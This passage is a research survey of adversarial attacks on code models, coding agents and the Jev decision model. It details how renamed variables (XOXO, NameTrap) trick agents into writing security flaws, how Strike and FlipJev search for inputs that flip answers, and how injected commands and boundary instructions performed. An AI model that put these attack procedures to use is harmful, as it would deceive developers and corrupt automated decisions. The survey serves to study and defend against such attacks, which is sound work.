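XOXO depends on a renaming that reviewers will accept. To measure this, Štorek and colleagues counted the names changed and the places in the code that changed as a result, and computed CodeBLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the similarity of two pieces of code. CodeBLEU combines the overlap in wording with comparisons of the programs' syntax and of how data moves through them.

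On the code-writing tasks, the changed code scored above 98 for most models. Successful attacks on Claude changed one name in about two or three places. On defect detection, GCGS changed an average of about ten places and scored about 93, while the earlier attacks changed 17 to 32 places and scored 82 to 88. The scores were closer on clone detection. Against CodeBERT, GCGS scored 93.1 and RNNS scored 92.4, though GCGS changed fewer names.

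But high scores are almost guaranteed here. Consistent renaming doesn't change a program's syntax or data flow, so it can lower only the part of CodeBLEU that compares wording. In a long prompt, one or two new names lower that part only slightly. None of the three measures checks whether the new name makes sense.

In one example from the first version, the attacker renamed a password variable with a term from networking code. This barely changes the CodeBLEU score, but a code reviewer would probably question it. The Copilot demonstration used a much more ordinary renaming. An attacker limited to such names would have fewer to choose from and would probably succeed less often.

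### Defences

A common defence against adversarial inputs is adversarial fine-tuning, which means training the model further on inputs that have misled it, together with the right answers. Štorek and colleagues used GCGS to find such inputs in the training data for defect detection, mixed them with the original data and trained the three classifiers on the result. Then they ran GCGS again:

| Model | Before | After |
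|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.18% (259 queries) | 99.35% (57) |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.11% (229) | 99.93% (30) |
| CodeT5+ | 97.76% (177) | 87.42% (444) |

Only CodeT5+ became harder to mislead, improving by about ten points compared with ordinary GCGS. The paper reports 12.47 points, which is the difference from the warmed-up attack. The other two models seem to have become easier to mislead, though Štorek and colleagues think this may be chance variation between runs. They also suggest that the models' small size may have contributed.

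The defence may work better against an attacker who can't search again. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) fine-tuned a model that finds code matching a description, and it resisted adversarial inputs prepared in advance. In the GCGS experiment, the attacker ran a new search on each fine-tuned model and could look for names that the extra training hadn't covered. This is only a possible explanation, because the two experiments involve different tasks. Neither shows what fine-tuning would do for a large model that writes code.

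Removing descriptive names from the code before it reaches the model would block renamings altogether. But models use those names to interpret a project, so the quality of their code could fall considerably. An assistant could also process code from each contributor separately, but there is no reliable way yet to measure how much each part of a prompt influences the result.

Assistants could keep a record of where the code in each prompt came from. That wouldn't prevent an attack, but it would help investigators trace one afterwards. Storing the records would be expensive, and the provider might already have withdrawn the model involved. Asking developers to approve the gathered code before every request would take up much of the time the assistant is meant to save.

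Another approach is to check the model's output instead of its input. Programs that scan code for known insecure patterns can miss the flaws that XOXO causes, because these are usually missing checks. They also raise many false alarms, and an assistant that has to respond immediately can run only simple scans. Štorek and colleagues didn't test these defences systematically.

They also tested code writing only on single Python functions. They argue that real assistants would be more vulnerable, because these assistants gather more code, and the code is more relevant to the request. That's possible, but a single renamed variable might also matter less in a longer prompt.

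The benchmarks also gave the attacker an advantage that a real one may not have. GCGS searched for a renaming that worked with one exact prompt, and was then scored on that same prompt. A real victim might have another file open or word the request differently. Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that a renaming may not carry over to a different prompt. The Copilot attack still worked after the variable was moved to another file, but that is only one example.

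## Variable names and code rewrites against coding agents in 2026

The models attacked so far had to answer immediately from a fixed prompt. Many developers now use coding agents, in which a language model repeatedly opens files, runs commands, edits code and reads the results before deciding what to do next. An agent might be harder to mislead with a variable name, since it can look up where the variable comes from or run the project's tests. But it also reads much more code, and strangers may have written some of it.

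### Random rewrites of whole projects

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, tested coding agents on rewritten code without searching for rewrites that make them fail. They used 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks in which an agent has to fix a reported bug in a real project. A program rewrote each project with three meaning-preserving transformations, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included renaming local variables, swapping the branches of a condition and inserting code that never runs.

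The researchers tested two agents, each with four models. Every combination attempted each task 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 rewritten versions, for a total of 17,280 runs. They needed the repetition because an agent can fail a task it usually solves, even when the project is unchanged.

The rewrites lowered the share of solved tasks by at most 6.7 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant in six of the 16 combinations of agent, model and benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest drop, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. Some agents noticed the changes. In one run, an agent checked the project's history, saw that the odd code came from the latest commit and undid it. Mahmud and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound, because an attacker who used the agent's replies to choose the rewrites could only do more damage.

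Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, gave a project's own files, functions and variables plausible new names throughout. On SWE-bench Verified, this lowered the success rates of three models by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 72.8% to 66.8% and took more than twice as many actions as before.

Part of this effect may arise because new names make familiar projects harder to recognise. SWE-bench Verified uses well-known projects that the models have probably seen in training. Chen, Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. Renaming, together with their other rewrites, left its success rate unchanged at 17.27%. That is only 19 solved tasks, so the test could have missed a small drop, but the result suggests that renaming does less harm in projects the model doesn't already know.

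### NameTrap

In NameTrap, an attack by Chang and colleagues, the attacker tries to make a coding agent introduce one chosen type of security flaw. The attacker publishes an unfinished Python file with misleading names, and a developer later asks the agent to complete it. The file contains no flaw and no instructions to the agent.

To build test files, the researchers took code from the 100 most popular projects on GitHub. They ran two scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, which look for known insecure patterns, and deleted the lines that the scanners flagged. This left 200 files with gaps. The flaws were unsafe system commands, cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in someone else's web page), weak cryptography and unsafe loading of stored data. An agent then completed each file ten times with its original names. The researchers kept a file only if the scanners found the chosen flaw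 in none of the ten completions.

The attack works as follows:

1. An agent renames things in the file to fit a theme written for the chosen flaw. For example, the new names might imply that someone has already checked the data.
2. A fresh session of the agent fills the gap, and the scanners check the result.
3. If they find the flaw, the attacker keeps the renamed file, without the completed part, as bait. Otherwise the agent renames more, for up to ten rounds.
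4. The attacker checks that only names have changed.

The main experiment compared these names with random and neutral ones in six agents. All six ran the same model, a compressed version of Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters. The table gives the share of completed files that contained the chosen flaw.

| Agent | Original names | Neutral names | Random names | Chosen names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
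| OpenCode | 0% | 13.1% | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| Claude Code | 0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| Codex | 0% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 24.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 0% | 8.0% | 5.6% | 26.7% |
| Aider | 0% | 8.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |
| OpenHands | 0% | 1.3% | 10.4% | 23.4% |
| Average | 0% | 6.6% | 11.8% | 31.1% |

The original names serve as a control for flaws the agent would have written anyway. The control is only partial, because the zeros come from the screening. A file on which the agent writes the flaw in 10% of its attempts still has a 35% chance of passing a screening of ten attempts. Some flaws in the other columns may therefore have nothing to do with the names.

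Neutral names help with this problem because they show what happens when someone renames things without trying to mislead the agent. Any flaws that the screening missed will also affect the results for neutral names, so the 6.6% is a better baseline than zero. Random names also remove useful information, so they test whether an agent writes insecure code just because it can't tell what the program is for. This seems to happen sometimes, but the chosen names did better than the random ones by 19.3 points on average, a gap that confusion alone can't easily explain.

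The chosen names had already produced the flaw once, in step 2, while Chang and colleagues describe no such selection for the controls, the random and neutral names. Trying ten sets of random names per file and keeping one that worked would probably have raised the 11.8%. Part of the 19.3 points may therefore come from selection rather than from what the names mean.

The samples are also small. The percentages appear to reflect about eight to 16 bait files per agent, with ten attempts on each, and Claude Code's 70% for weak cryptography seems to come from a single file. Files for which the attacker found no bait are excluded, so the 31.1% is the chance that a bait works once the attacker has one. That is the relevant figure for an attacker who can choose which files to publish.

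The researchers tried ten models in three of the agents, and the results varied a lot. In OpenCode, success rates ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini to 75.0% for Gemma 4 31B, but Gemma reached only 11.8% in Codex. None of the ten was among the strongest models available at the time.

A real attacker may not know which model the victim uses. When models were given bait made with another model, they wrote unsafe system commands at least once in 65.5% of the pairings. In OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote cross-site scripting flaws in at least 90% of its attempts on every other model's bait. These figures probably overstate how well the bait transfers, because the researchers had screened the original files only with the model used to make the bait. DeepSeek V4 Flash might well have written the same flaws with the original names.

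### Rewriting code around a vulnerability

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that look for security flaws. It presents rewriting as a defence that a software project could use to slow down criminals who scan its code with an agent. The same rewrites might also help someone hide a flaw from an agent that reviews code.

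The idea came from watching agents work on successive versions of the same software. An agent would often find a flaw in one version and miss it in the next, although the program and the flaw were unchanged. In one case, the developers had only moved two function calls into separate files, and the agent followed false leads until its budget ran out.

Zhu and colleagues collected common types of rewriting from about 2,000 real changes to C and C++ programs and tested the 21 most frequent, such as moving repeated code into a shared function or adding checks on the values that functions return. A language model applied these rewrites without being told where the flaw was. The researchers then ran each project's tests, compared its outputs on other inputs and confirmed that the flaw was still there. They also inspected 63 rewrites by hand and judged 58 equivalent to the original. The other five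 changed only how the program handled missing values.

The agents had to find the flaw and write an input that would crash the program. On average, nine combinations of model and agent succeeded in 32.8% of attempts on the original code and 19.1% after a single type of rewriting. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex fell from 63.3% to 36.8%. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the strongest models tested, lost more than half of its successes. In the failures the researchers examined, the agent usually submitted an input that didn't work, and it ran out of budget in only 20% of them. Even quadrupling the budget didn't restore the original success rate.

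The main success rates come from only ten tasks, each attempted three times, and the researchers had chosen tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve. A test on eight random tasks gave similar drops, so this selection probably doesn't explain the result. A bigger limitation is that the agents were told to read the source code without compiling or running the program. An agent that could run it might notice that an input fails and try again.

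#### Fixed rules or a language model

Most earlier work used fixed rules to rewrite code. To test whether using a language model instead makes a difference, Zhu and colleagues used each method to make five simple changes: removing comments, reformatting, renaming variables, replacing if-else chains with switch statements, and inserting code that never runs. For four of the five changes, the agents did about equally well whichever method made the change.

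Renaming was the exception, as the language model chose misleading names that suited the surrounding code, and these confused the agents more than names from fixed rules did. This renaming alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success in Codex from 63.3% to 30.0%, while removing comments cut it to 53.3%.

#### Location and size

The researchers also restricted some rewrites to the functions active when the program crashes. For most of the rewrites tested, agents did better with this restriction than when the changes could be anywhere, even though it put the changes close to the flaw. Perhaps changes elsewhere create false leads on the way to the flaw.

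The amount of changed code seemed to matter less. The most effective rewrite, which replaced manual memory management with automatic, typically changed 368 lines and left the agents with an average success rate of about 11%. Another rewrite renamed parts of the program but kept the old names as aliases. It changed about 7,200 lines, but the agents still succeeded about 17% of the time.

Neither comparison fully separates the effect of a rewrite's location from the effect of its size. Restricting a rewrite to a few functions usually makes it smaller, and the comparison of line counts involves different types of rewriting. A better test would make the same type of change to the same number of lines in different places.

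### Strike: searching structure and names together

Researchers are still improving score-guided searches, at least for smaller models. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5 with a method called Strike. Each of these models reads a piece of code and gives one answer, so none of them is an agent.

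Strike first changes the code's structure. A language model proposes ten versions of each small block, with unused code added, control structures rewritten or independent statements reordered. Strike keeps the five valid versions closest to the original, tests combinations of them on the target model and builds on those that lower the score. If none succeeds, it renames identifiers in the best version found.

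The renaming stage is a greedy search with one change. An ordinary greedy search stops when no single step improves the score, so it can get stuck at a local optimum when a better result is two or more steps away.

Suppose a classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.58, and the best renaming available would raise this to 0.60. An ordinary greedy search would stop at 0.58. Strike makes the change anyway and then tests all the remaining renamings again. With the new name in place, another renaming that had no effect before might lower the probability to 0.47 and change the answer. (These numbers are made up.)

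Strike stops after two moves in a row that fail to improve on the version before them. It keeps the best version it has found, so unsuccessful moves waste queries but don't worsen the final result. Its search is limited because it renames each variable at most once and rarely gets past more than one bad move at a time. GCGS also accepts bad moves, but it doesn't rescore the remaining names afterwards.

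Duan and colleagues compared Strike with four earlier attacks. The strongest of the four were ALERT, which renames variables, and CODA, which borrows structures and names from programs with a different label. The table gives average success rates over the three models.

| Task | Strike | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 35.50% | 24.55% (CODA) |
| Vulnerability detection | 98.54% | 93.32% (CODA) |
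| Writing a summary of the code | 73.51% | 48.44% (ALERT) |

As with GCGS, clone detection is the most informative test, because the vulnerability classifiers were right only 64–65% of the time before the attack. For summaries, an attack succeeded if the new summary shared no run of four words with the reference, so a correct summary in different words could count as a successful attack.

The comparison doesn't show how much the non-improving moves contributed, since the attacks also differ in what they may change. Duan and colleagues varied the limit on these moves from one to three, and the success rate levelled off around their default of two. Renaming as a whole mattered more than structural changes. For CodeBERT, the average success rate over the three tasks fell from 76.95% to 63.04% without the structural changes and to 28.89% without the renaming.

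Rewriting a program's structure is more likely to change what it does than renaming its variables. The researchers could run about 88% of the vulnerability examples, and more than 98% of these behaved the same after the rewrite. For the other two tasks, they had only automatic checks of the code and people's ratings of how similar it looked to the original.

### Meaning in place of a score

Strike picks new names that resemble the old ones and chooses among them using the target model's score. NameTrap instead starts with an idea of which names would make an insecure choice look normal, and uses a language model to write them. The attacker gets at most ten trials per file and learns only whether each one produced the flaw. The attack doesn't require log probabilities or queries to the victim's own model.

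The change has gone furthest in attacks that try to make an agent write code with a particular flaw. Chang and colleagues found that XOXO succeeded only 2.1% of the time with 200 queries, compared with 23.4–56.0% for NameTrap. But 200 queries is few for XOXO, which had needed thousands per function to make Claude write insecure code. The comparison therefore shows mainly that knowing what a name suggests can greatly reduce the search. Attackers still have good reason to use the score against small classifiers that return probabilities.

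### Defences

Chang and colleagues added a sentence to the developer's request telling the agent to avoid known types of vulnerability. Across 30 combinations of agent and model, this lowered NameTrap's average success rate only from 22.3% to 19.2%, and it rose in 15 of them. They suggest that the reminder doesn't contradict the names, which make the insecure choice look like the project's normal practice.

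The researchers also ran seven security tools on the bait files before any agent had completed them. None reported the chosen flaw, which wasn't in the code yet. The researchers recommend scanning the agent's finished code, which should work much better. An attack counted as a success only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged the result, so running the same two scanners would have caught every successful attack in the experiment. An attacker who knew this could look for flaws that the scanners miss.

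An agent could also rewrite suspicious code before working on it. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a separate budget for this and told it which type of change the code contained. It recovered an average of 25.9 points of its lost success on simple changes, such as renaming, but only 3.5 on changes taken from real development. Renaming variables based on what the code does might therefore weaken NameTrap too, though nobody has tested this on its bait files.

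Duan and colleagues tested adversarial fine-tuning against Strike. On vulnerability detection, the fine-tuned models answered correctly on an average of 68.62% of a separate set of Strike's successful attacks. But random guessing between two answers would get about 50%, and the test, unlike the one for GCGS, didn't include a new search against the fine-tuned models.

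## One short text that changes answers across tasks

Most of the attacks described so far need a new search for every review, program or project, but with a universal text the attacker has to search only once. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published FlipJev, a search for such texts on TypeSafe's model Jev. Most of the texts it found transferred poorly to other datasets, but the one mentioned earlier flipped 90–100% of the answers on five of them.

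### Typed decision models

Jev is a typed decision model, which gives a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question. With a Noul question, the developer supplies a statement and Jev estimates how likely it is to be true. A Choice question comes with a list of options, and a Score question asks for a rating on a scale. A developer can ask several questions about the same content in one request, and Jev answers each separately.

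Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) gives the example of a support ticket from a customer whose payouts had failed again. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the billing team should handle the ticket, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day and 0.07 that they were asking for a refund. The answers took 0.45 seconds. A program could then send the ticket to the billing team and mark it urgent before anyone had read it.

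But the customer wrote the ticket, so they could add a sentence that changes these answers. Jev could also be answering different questions for a patent office or a news site, unlike a classifier trained only to sort tickets, and one universal text might work on all three. An attacker can open an account, choose a question and some documents with known answers, and run the whole search there. The victim's application receives only the finished text, so it can't detect the search from unusual traffic.

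Liu and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found texts that carry over between tasks. Both studies searched on a model whose weights the researchers had, but nobody outside TypeSafe has Jev's weights.

### How the search works

The attacker adds a text of at most 32 tokens to the end of a document, after a blank line. The document itself stays the same. The aim is to turn a correct "yes" to a Noul question into "no", so the score is the probability of "no", written P(no). The search runs as follows:

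1. Start with a short text written by hand, called the seed.
2. Make 64 new texts. For each one, pick one of the best texts so far, with higher-ranked texts more likely, and make one to three small edits.
3. Add each new text to the document, send it to Jev and read P(no).
4. Rank the old and new texts together and keep the best 16.
5. If the best text changes the answer, check it with more queries. Otherwise, return to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

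This search resembles the genetic algorithm for word substitutions, but the texts can change length and new words need not be synonyms of the ones they replace. About a third of the edits delete one or more words. Others insert a word, replace one, swap two, combine two retained texts or add a few random characters. New words come from a list of about 110 entries, mostly punctuation and general words about questions and answers. After every ten rounds without progress, the search makes one more edit to each new text, so that it tries texts less similar to those it already has.

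The search creates new texts by editing words, which takes almost no time. If a language model wrote the texts, Jev would spend most of its time waiting. With word edits and six to eight requests running in parallel, Liu and colleagues could send about 65,000 queries an hour.

#### Ranking the texts

A text that changes the answer always ranks above one that doesn't. Within each of these groups, the search ranks texts by

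P(no) − 0.0025 × number of tokens

Suppose three texts have 30, 28 and 8 tokens and give P(no) values of 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47. The 30-token text ranks first because it is the only one above 0.5. After the length penalty, the 28-token text scores 0.42 and the 8-token text scores 0.45, so the 8-token text ranks second despite its slightly lower P(no).

Every request also includes the same question in three other forms, and the search uses the answers to these only to break ties. One form is a Choice question with the options "yes" and "no". The other two repeat the Noul and Choice questions with a boundary instruction, which tells Jev to treat the content as untrusted and not to follow any instructions in it.

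The search needs feedback from Jev here. In a small comparison on three long emails, random edits to the seed never raised P(no) above 0.07 in 1,500 queries. The full search changed the answer on one email and raised P(no) to 0.48 on the other two. In the attacks on code-writing models, by contrast, an unguided search did nearly as well as a guided one.

#### Confirming and shortening a text

Jev can return different probabilities for the same request, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 on the attacked emails. If the variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.035, a text that gives 0.48 on average will exceed 0.5 in about 28% of single queries. A search that tries thousands of texts will therefore find many that exceed 0.5 only by chance.

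The search therefore sends a promising text three more times and accepts it only if the model answers wrongly again at least twice. The text with an average of 0.48 would pass this check about 20% of the time. Its chance of acceptance falls from 28% with the first query alone to about 6% with the added check.

Once it has a confirmed text, the search tries deleting each word, from right to left. It keeps a deletion if a single query still gives the wrong answer. Because one wrong answer can occur by chance, it then confirms the shortened text again and goes back to the longer version if the check fails.

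### From one document to many

To find a universal text, Liu and colleagues changed only the score. They added each candidate text x to ten training documents and averaged the results:

f(x) = (1/10) Σᵢ P(no | document i followed by x)

Averaging ranks a text with a moderate effect on every document above a text with a large effect on only one. Suppose one text gives P(no) = 0.95 on a single document and 0.10 on the other nine, while another gives 0.45 on all ten. Their scores are 0.185 and 0.45, so the second text ranks higher even though it hasn't changed any answers. A few more improvements could raise P(no) above 0.5 on all ten documents. Averaging also makes the score less noisy. If the variation is independent between queries, the standard deviation falls from about 0.035 to 0.011.

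Each candidate now takes ten queries instead of one. The limit was 5,000 candidates, or 50,000 queries, which would take about 45 minutes at the speed measured on emails. The universal searches on nine datasets cost about $27 in total, or $3 per text. Separate searches for 180 documents cost about $25. At these rates, an attacker with 1,000 documents would pay around $140 for separate searches, but $3 for a universal text.

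### Fixed commands, separate searches and universal texts

Before running the search, the researchers tried common prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the content. The task was to decide whether an email mentioned a machine-learning course. The injections included direct requests for the wrong answer, commands to ignore earlier instructions and forged copies of Jev's own output. None changed a correct answer in 10,240 tests. These tests probably used only around 1,000 different injected emails, because the researchers counted each one for all four forms of the question and sent it two or three times. Five of the injections also failed on the study's 11 other datasets, which include the nine in the table below.

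Fixed injections do change Jev's answers on some tasks. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, added four fixed injections to a wider range of content for the same version of Jev. They found that 46.3% of its correct answers changed under at least one of the four, and each injection alone changed 15–32%. Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *JevBreak*, found that a bare command worked only 1–2% of the time, but a false note that someone had already approved the answer worked considerably more often.

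The difference may come from the tasks. Birur and colleagues also ran a guided search, and on Jev it rarely succeeded when the content made the answer clear, as with the type of a contract clause. It nearly always succeeded when Jev had to pick from several plausible options, such as which file a bug fix had changed. Most questions in FlipJev have clear answers, and on the nine datasets the researchers used only documents for which Jev gave the correct "yes" a probability of at least 0.8.

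The guided search changed many of these confident answers. For the separate searches, the researchers chose 20 documents from each dataset and allowed 2,000 queries per document. They found a confirmed text for 58 of the 180 documents (32%), after a median of 1,380 queries. The success rate was still rising when the searches reached this limit. The researchers then retested each of the 58 texts with ten new queries. Only 50 produced the wrong answer at least six times, so roughly one in seven successes was unreliable.

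They then tested one universal text per dataset on documents not used in the search. These texts changed 114 of 264 answers (43%), while a neutral note changed none.

| Dataset | Question | Separate searches | Universal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC questions | about a person? | 65% | 57% |
| AG News | about sports? | 30% | 10% |
| DBpedia entries | about a company? | 5% | 63% |
| Yahoo! Answers | about sports? | 45% | 33% |
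| Patent abstracts | about chemistry or metallurgy? | 30% | 67% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | about computer science? | 40% | 10% |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | about space or astronomy? | 55% | 42% |
| European human rights cases | about torture or inhuman treatment? | 15% | 57% |
| Full scientific papers | about computer science? | 5% | 50% |

On four datasets, the universal text did better than the separate searches, most likely because a universal search could use 25 times as many queries. A separate search could in principle have found the same text, but on DBpedia, the gap between 5% and 63% suggests that the separate searches missed many texts that would have worked.

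The two universal texts that reached only 10% came from searches in which the average over the training documents never rose above 0.5. All the searches used the same seed, which by itself changed no answers on any of the nine datasets.

Most of the changed answers were low-confidence. When the researchers retested the universal texts, P(no) averaged no more than 0.55 on any dataset. Many applications act automatically only on confident answers. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that sends any Noul answer between 0.3 and 0.7 to a person. Such a service would catch many of these errors, but an attacker could use the same texts to flood its reviewers with cases. A filter that blocks content only when Jev is confident would let many of the attacked documents through.

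The researchers also tested only changes from a correct "yes" to "no". A text that makes Jev answer "yes" without naming the subject might be much harder to find.

### How well the texts carry over

To test transfer between tasks, Liu and colleagues added each dataset's universal text to 20 documents from each of the other eight datasets, giving 72 pairs. On average, a text changed 18% of the answers on another dataset.

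The results vary widely around the average. In 51 of the 72 pairs, the text changed fewer than 20% of the answers, while in 11 it changed at least half. The text found on full scientific papers accounts for at least five of those 11. It changed 90–100% of the answers on news items, DBpedia entries, patents, newsgroup posts and abstracts of scientific papers, and 45% on human rights cases. The average over the 64 pairs that don't involve this text is at most about 13%.

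The same text changed only half of the answers on the full papers it came from. Document length may be part of the reason. The papers average 2,831 tokens, while the documents in the five datasets where it changed 90–100% of answers average between 50 and 283. The text may have a much larger effect after a short news item than at the end of a long paper. The human rights cases fit this explanation, since they are nearly as long as the papers. But TREC questions and Yahoo! posts are also short, and the text did less well on both, so length can't fully explain the difference.

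The other tasks cover a fairly narrow range. One of the five asks whether an abstract is about computer science, which is nearly the same as the original question. All nine questions ask whether a document belongs to some category, and the correct answer is always "yes". The result doesn't show that the text would also work on other kinds of decisions, such as which tool an agent should use next.

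The effect of a universal text also depends on the form of the question. Five of the texts changed no answers on their own datasets when the researchers asked the same thing as a Choice question. A developer could have avoided these five attacks by using Choice questions, but that wouldn't stop an attacker who knew about the change. New searches against the Choice form on three datasets produced texts that changed 30–83% of the answers.

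An attacker who doesn't know how a victim has set up Jev can't be sure that a universal text will work. They could guess the victim's question and try several texts on their own account first, which would still require no queries to the victim.

### Whether the right answer stays the same

Liu and colleagues use a list of forbidden words for each dataset to keep the added text from naming the subject of the question. The list for the sports questions, for example, includes "team", "league" and "coach". They base their claim that the added text doesn't change the right answer on this restriction.

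This argument is strong for long documents. A court decision about torture is still about torture after someone adds a dozen general words to the end. The search also has too few words available to add much information about chemistry or astronomy, even indirectly.

The argument is weakest for the TREC dataset, where each document is a single question averaging 15 tokens. The universal text for this dataset adds 12 more and itself looks like part of a question. When Jev has to say whether "this question" is about a person, it's no longer obvious which question that means, so some of the changed answers may be reasonable. But leaving out TREC hardly affects the total, since the universal texts still changed 97 of the other 234 answers (41%).

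The researchers recognised that forbidding words can't protect every kind of question. They also attacked Jev on judging whether film reviews were positive, where an added text can make a review less positive without naming any particular subject. The universal text changed 13 of 30 answers on this task, but the researchers left these results out of the totals.

They describe no check by human readers on the other nine datasets. Experience with other attacks on Jev suggests that such a check is worthwhile. Hu and colleagues had a language model write background information meant to be irrelevant to the question. After other language models reviewed these additions, they kept only 43%, because the rest might have changed the right answer. Lan and colleagues had two language models answer each altered question independently. When they counted only attacks for which both models still gave the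 original answer, the success rate on Jev fell from 69.7% to 36.6%.

Those attacks could rewrite the content or add new facts, so the FlipJev texts would probably do much better in a similar review. Still, the word lists show only that certain words are missing, not that a careful reader would give the same answer.

### What makes the texts work

A universal text might work because Jev treats it as an instruction, or because a particular pattern of words pushes the answer towards "no" regardless of meaning. To find out which, Liu and colleagues changed the texts and tested them again:

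| Version of the universal text | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Original | 46% |
| One key word that makes no request deleted | 4% |
| Word for the negative answer replaced with its opposite | 3% |
| Word for the negative answer deleted | 0% |
| Only the word for the negative answer | 0% |
| Same tokens in random order | 0% |

(The original rate is slightly higher than before because the researchers used new queries. Some of the changes didn't apply to every text.)

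These results show that the exact wording matters. They are also evidence that the changed answers are real errors, because if the added words had made the documents ambiguous, the same words in a different order should have led to at least some of the same answers.

They are weaker evidence about how the texts work. With the original texts, P(no) averaged between 0.36 and 0.55, depending on the dataset, so even a slightly weaker text could bring P(no) back below 0.5 for many of the changed answers. A version that lowers P(no) from 0.55 to 0.45 keeps most of the effect but counts as a complete failure. The average probabilities for each version would have been more informative.

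The boundary instruction, a warning not to follow instructions in the content, provides better evidence about whether Jev was obeying the added text. The warning increased the number of changed answers from 122 to 155 out of 264, when it should have reduced the number if Jev were obeying the text. It cut the number from 42 to 7 on four datasets but raised it from 80 to 148 out of 150 on the other five. The text for abstracts of scientific papers, one of the two weakest, changed three answers without the warning and all 30 with it.

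This probably happens because the warning shares some words with the texts. On three of these datasets, deleting the key word from the text made it harmless under the ordinary question, but with the warning, the shortened text still changed 19 to 30 of the 30 answers. The warning contains the deleted word, so it seems to have supplied the missing part of the pattern. A warning in different words might work better, but the researchers tested only this one.

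Liu and colleagues conclude that Jev treats the most effective texts as a second question and wrongly uses them as evidence about the first. The results for the Choice form also fit this explanation, since an instruction in the content should affect both forms of the question. This is an interpretation, because they couldn't examine the model's internal workings.

### Jev and its competitors

Before publication, Liu and colleagues reported the universal texts to TypeSafe, along with the exact inputs and Jev's responses. They mention no reply.

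All their experiments used one version, Jev 1.13, from September 2026. At the time, they knew of no other closed commercial model of this kind, but according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), OpenAI launched its Decisions API on October 6 and Microsoft announced Microsoft-Decision-1 three days later. TypeSafe has since released Jev 1.14.

Other decision models are also vulnerable to added text, often more so than Jev. Birur and colleagues, using seven models, searched for a separate text for each document and each wrong answer. They got the intended wrong answer in 36.6% of cases on Jev 1.13, 31.6% on Jev 1.14 and 88.2% on OpenAI's model. These rates aren't comparable with FlipJev's because the added texts could simply assert the wrong answer. Birur and colleagues didn't test universal texts.

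A text found on one model might also work on another. When Hu and colleagues sent eight open decision models the altered inputs they had developed on Jev, 34.0–51.7% of the correct answers changed. But they had tailored each alteration to a single question, so we still don't know whether a universal text found on Jev would mislead other models.

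## Searching when the model returns only text

FlipJev relied on Jev's probabilities, but most large language model services return only text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log probabilities. Each endpoint is one model at one provider.

If the classifier in the restaurant example had returned only labels, the first 11 of its 12 replies would have been "positive". The five deletions would have shown no difference between "delicious" and "brought", and the attacker would have had no reason to prefer "flavourful" to "tasty".

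### Working back from a wrong answer

Labels become informative close to the point where the answer changes, so label-only attacks start on the far side of it. The attacker first changes the text so heavily that the model gets it wrong. The search then moves back towards the original and checks at each step that the answer is still wrong. In the notation used earlier, it tries to

maximise similarity(x, x′), subject to F(x′) ≠ y

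The attacker can calculate the similarity without contacting the target model, so the search has a score again. Only the condition costs a query.

Some attacks on image classifiers already worked this way when Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, applied the idea to text with a genetic algorithm. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, use a simpler search:

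1. Replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the answer is wrong.
2. Put the original words back one at a time, trying first the word that would bring the text closest to the original. Keep a word only if the answer stays wrong.
3. For the words that are still changed, look for synonyms that are closer to the original and still give a wrong answer. Then return to step 2.

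Suppose the random start turns the restaurant sentence into "The amiable server fetched flavourful broth", which the classifier rates as negative. The search can restore "waiter" and "brought" without changing the answer, but restoring any of the other three words makes it "positive" again. In step 3, the search might replace "flavourful" with "tasty". It can then also restore "soup", which leaves two changed words, compared with three for the ranked greedy search.

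Against a convolutional classifier on short film reviews, the random start changed 39% of the words and the finished attack changed 11%. On much longer reviews, the share fell from 31% to 3%.

Chen and colleagues compared RL-ATTACK with four label-only attacks on SNLI: HQA-Attack, SSPAttack, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack. All four reduced BERT's accuracy to 1.30% at 1,000 queries. RL-ATTACK, which uses the model's output probabilities, reduced it to 2.03% with an average of 13 queries. Chen and colleagues warn that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The query counts aren't directly comparable, because 1,000 is a budget and 13 is the average number actually used.

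The identical 1.30% comes from a shared random start. Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain that the attacks they compared, which include three of these four, all begin from the same start, and that this start decides whether an attack succeeds. The remaining queries only improve the text. The four attacks do differ in how much they alter it, changing between 15.9% and 19.9% of the words.

### What a small budget does to label-only attacks

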